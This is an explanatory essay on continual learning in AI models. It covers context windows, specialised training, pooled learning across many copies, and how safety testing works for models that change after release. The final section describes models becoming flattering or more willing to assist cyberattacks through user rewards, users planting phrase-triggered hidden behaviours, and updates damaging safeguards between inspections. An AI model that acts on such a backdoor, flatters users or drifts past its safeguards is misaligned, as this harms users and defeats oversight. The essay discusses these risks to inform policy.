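Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a model can often read what an employee would have to learn. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that users of Anthropic's coding tool rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. A programmer might need six months to understand a large codebase, but the model can read it into its context window.

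Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code acts as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it means the context window can hold everything the programmer had to learn. They may both be right about programming, but it is unclear how many other jobs have such a complete written record.

They also discussed video editing. Amodei expects a future model to watch Patel's earlier interviews, read viewers' reactions, study past edits and ask his staff questions. Patel said models now did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips, up from five the year before. The improvement had come from new models rather than from working with him, and he still couldn't help them get better the way he could help an employee. Amodei guessed that within one to three years AI would match an editor with six months' experience.

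Amodei estimates that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. If it takes a week, six months of full-time reading would come to about 26 million tokens, far more than GPT-6 Astra's window of just over one million. A model wouldn't need most of that text, but somebody would have to know which parts to keep. He describes longer context windows as an engineering problem rather than a research problem. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel objects that even if a model became brilliant within a session, the experience would be wasted unless it got back into the weights.

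Amodei also thinks continual learning has a good chance of being solved within a year or two, but that AI companies could earn trillions of dollars without it. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Mowshowitz, who doesn't sell AI models, also called Patel "remarkably obsessed" with continual learning in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

### Training a model for one workplace

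Where reading isn't enough, a company could train a specialised model. Some critics imagine doing this in layers. A developer could train a general model on law, then on one country's law, and a large firm could train it further for its own departments. Notes and searches would only have to supply what the training didn't cover.

Patel objects that jobs contain too many small, local tasks. At a dinner he describes, a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model to classify images is a standard problem. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have some other small task next week. Patel thinks people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each of these tasks.

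How strong his objection is depends on what the training costs. Suppose the classification takes the biologist two hours a week and her time costs $40 an hour. If specialists charge $20,000 to build a suitable model, the model will take almost five years to pay for itself, and the laboratory may have changed its methods by then. If an AI system could prepare the examples and run the training for $200, the model would pay for itself in less than three weeks. Greenblatt thought that simple further training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems too, but that no company offered an easy way to do it.

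Even if training were cheaper, it would still need examples that someone has labeled correctly. The biologist can label dots, but a manager may not be able to label the moments when a clerk should have phoned a customer.

### Whether the weights have to keep changing

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says all learning is continual, and that it is strange to expect expertise from a system whose "weights never change" once people are using it. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continuously from their own experience.

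They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which Javed had presented in a March 2023 talk described in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). The hypothesis is that for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the learning system, or agent, so the agent can't represent the best possible behaviour for every situation. It has to use approximations, and it does better if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. A model prepared for every wholesaler would store a little information about thousands of customers, while one that kept learning could use its limited capacity on the customers it has.

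*The World Is Bigger!* develops a version of the hypothesis in which no agent can escape this limit, whatever its capacity, because the agent is part of the environment it is trying to deal with. Sutton makes a similar point informally when he says that the world must be more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents.

This is a good argument that a useful assistant has to keep adapting, but a weaker one that the adaptation has to be in the weights, since notes and context also adapt a model to its surroundings. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested that shared skills could be in the weights and personal details in the context, Javed accepted that context had a role. But he said the weights must also be able to change, because something that has been true for 20 years can stop being true. He gave the example of people who can't walk because they have lost the internal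 sense of where their limbs are, but who can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

That is another motor skill, and Huang asked whether more abstract abilities might develop differently. Sutton answered that the abilities differ in degree and that squirrels can do very abstract things, such as getting around each new obstacle on a bird feeder. He agreed that people also need to plan and imagine. An office worker uses both kinds of ability, but when a company policy changes after 20 years, updating it in writing is much easier than changing the way someone walks.

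Researchers are also divided on how close this kind of learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026 that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution that year. Lambert thought scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Bing Liu disagreed. Nobody had yet demonstrated a system that met his strict definition of learning on the job, which includes the system finding its own tasks and training data.

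Frequent updates might make the distinction less important. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report, says that in the discussion with Schulman and Millidge, the researchers expected the time between new versions to shrink from months to weeks, days and eventually hours. They thought the problem would only really be solved at that point. An office using a model updated that often might not notice whether it learned during the day or overnight.

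### A thousand copies of one worker

If a model could learn at work, it could combine the experience of many copies. On the 80% learning curve, the nth task takes n^(−0.32) times as long as the first. After 100 tasks, one worker needs about 23% of the original time. If 1,000 copies each did 100 tasks and pooled everything they learned, they would share the experience of 100,000 tasks, and on the same curve each would need about 2.5% of the original time.

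A task that first took an hour would therefore take about 14 minutes for the single worker and a minute and a half for a copy. A person doing ten tasks a day, 250 days a year, would need 40 years to do 100,000.

This calculation assumes that every lesson transfers fully to every copy, that the tasks are similar, and that the time can keep falling without reaching a floor. The table shows the effect of relaxing one assumption at a time.

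| Assumption | One worker after 100 tasks | 1,000 copies after 100 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Full transfer, similar tasks, no floor | 23% | 2.5% |
| Only a tenth of other copies' experience transfers | 23% | 5% |
| Half of the work depends on local knowledge that can't be pooled | 23% | 13% |
| A tenth of the original time can't be removed | 30% | 12% |

Poor transfer does less harm than one might expect, because even a tenth of so much experience is a lot. Local knowledge matters more, because once the copies have nearly eliminated the time spent learning the shared half of the job, almost all the remaining time goes to the half each copy has to learn alone.

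The 80% curve also comes mostly from factories. If the copies' progress instead followed an exponential curve, as individual people's often seems to, pooling would bring them to their limit sooner but couldn't take them past it.

**Confidentiality** could prevent much of the pooling. The wholesaler won't want a competitor's model to benefit from its customer records, and the pizza stores' experience didn't reach stores with other owners. If the wholesaler pools only its own ten copies' work, they share 1,000 tasks and reach about 11%. Patel expects AI companies to try to overcome this limit by subsidising customers who let models train on their work, and perhaps by denying the best models to those who refuse.

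Keeping a separate set of weights for each customer would protect confidentiality. Javed wants this because he doesn't want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what his model learns. But chips run a model efficiently only when it serves many requests at once. Patel estimates that one large model needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to run efficiently, and that a person with private weights might use computing power more than 100 times less efficiently. Large companies could therefore afford private weights much more easily than small ones.

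**Shared errors** grow with the number of copies. If 1,000 copies handled claims like Nadia's, their pooled record would contain thousands of complaints about refusals and no reports of overpayment. The copies might become very confident that generous decisions are good. A thousand people would start with different habits and might notice different things. Patel expects AI systems to become more varied if they learn from different experiences, but merging everything back into one model would remove some of that variety.

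Merging can also damage what the model already knows. According to the same Chinese report, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, a company that trains and runs models, warned that imitation and self-distillation cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. He said that reinforcement learning preserves general abilities better, partly because it changes the weights so little, but that this also means it adds little new knowledge.

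Diminishing returns set in once the copies have seen most of what the job involves. A problem that arises once in 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of appearing in one worker's first 100. If 1,000 copies each did 100 tasks, they would meet it about 100 times, and the last 90 would probably teach them little. Patel said in December 2025 that he expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth perhaps nothing new.

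Pooling may be most useful as a way to make up for slow learning. Kokotajlo suggested in a reply to Patel's December essay that a group of AI agents might need 1,000 times as much data as a person but still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies could gather it. On the simple curve, 1,000 copies that each learn 1,000 times less from a task would only match one person, at 23%. With 100,000 copies, the figure would fall to about 5%. Kokotajlo notes that this wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

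### Tests before release

Suppose a developer tests a model in March and releases it after finding that it can't carry out a serious cyberattack and refuses to help with one. By September, the model has learned from millions of programming sessions. It may have acquired the missing skill, or become more willing to help because users rewarded it for completing whatever they asked. The March results were accurate at the time but no longer describe the model people are using.

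According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that keep learning. In a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan likewise pointed out that many methods of evaluating AI and aligning it (getting it to behave as its developers intend) assume a single model that doesn't change.

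Patel adds that users could deliberately teach a shared model something harmful, such as a hidden behaviour that only a certain phrase triggers. A company's incentives could also be a problem. Lambert worries about a fast, personalised feedback loop between users and a system that a company controls, as with social media. A model that learned from whatever kept people using it might become more flattering, even if nobody intended it.

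In *8 Predictions*, Patel concludes that locking in safety regulation now would be a mistake. Many proposals assume that a company trains a model, tests it and then releases it. If models change every day, he says, release won't be a special moment, and such rules would entrench an outdated and possibly counterproductive method. If governments want to evaluate AI companies, he thinks monthly or quarterly risk inspections would make more sense.

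He is right that a law built entirely around release would miss a growing share of the risk. That is a reason to continue the checks after release, but it doesn't show that governments should wait. The inspections he prefers would also need a legal basis to be compulsory. A law could require tests before release and again after a set amount of further training, and let a regulator revise the methods as the technology changes. In late 2026, most models still keep the same weights between releases, so tests before release still catch many dangers before the public is exposed to them.

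Inspections at fixed intervals, like tests before release, can miss changes made to a model afterward. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, or 144 in a 30-day month. If each update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging a safeguard, the chance of at least one failure that month would be about 13%, and the damaged version could be in use for weeks before the next inspection.

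Companies could run automatic safety tests on every update and keep earlier weights so they could go back to them if an update failed. O'Neill says Cursor already scores each new version of Composer on an internal benchmark and discards it if it hasn't improved. Quick tests would miss problems that take experts weeks to find, so inspectors would still have work to do. They would have much more work if thousands of large customers each had their own version of the weights.

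Notes raise the same problem even when the weights don't change. An AI agent that starts work with an empty playbook may have hundreds of entries six months later, including methods that nobody tested before release. A rule that required new tests only after further training would not cover those methods.
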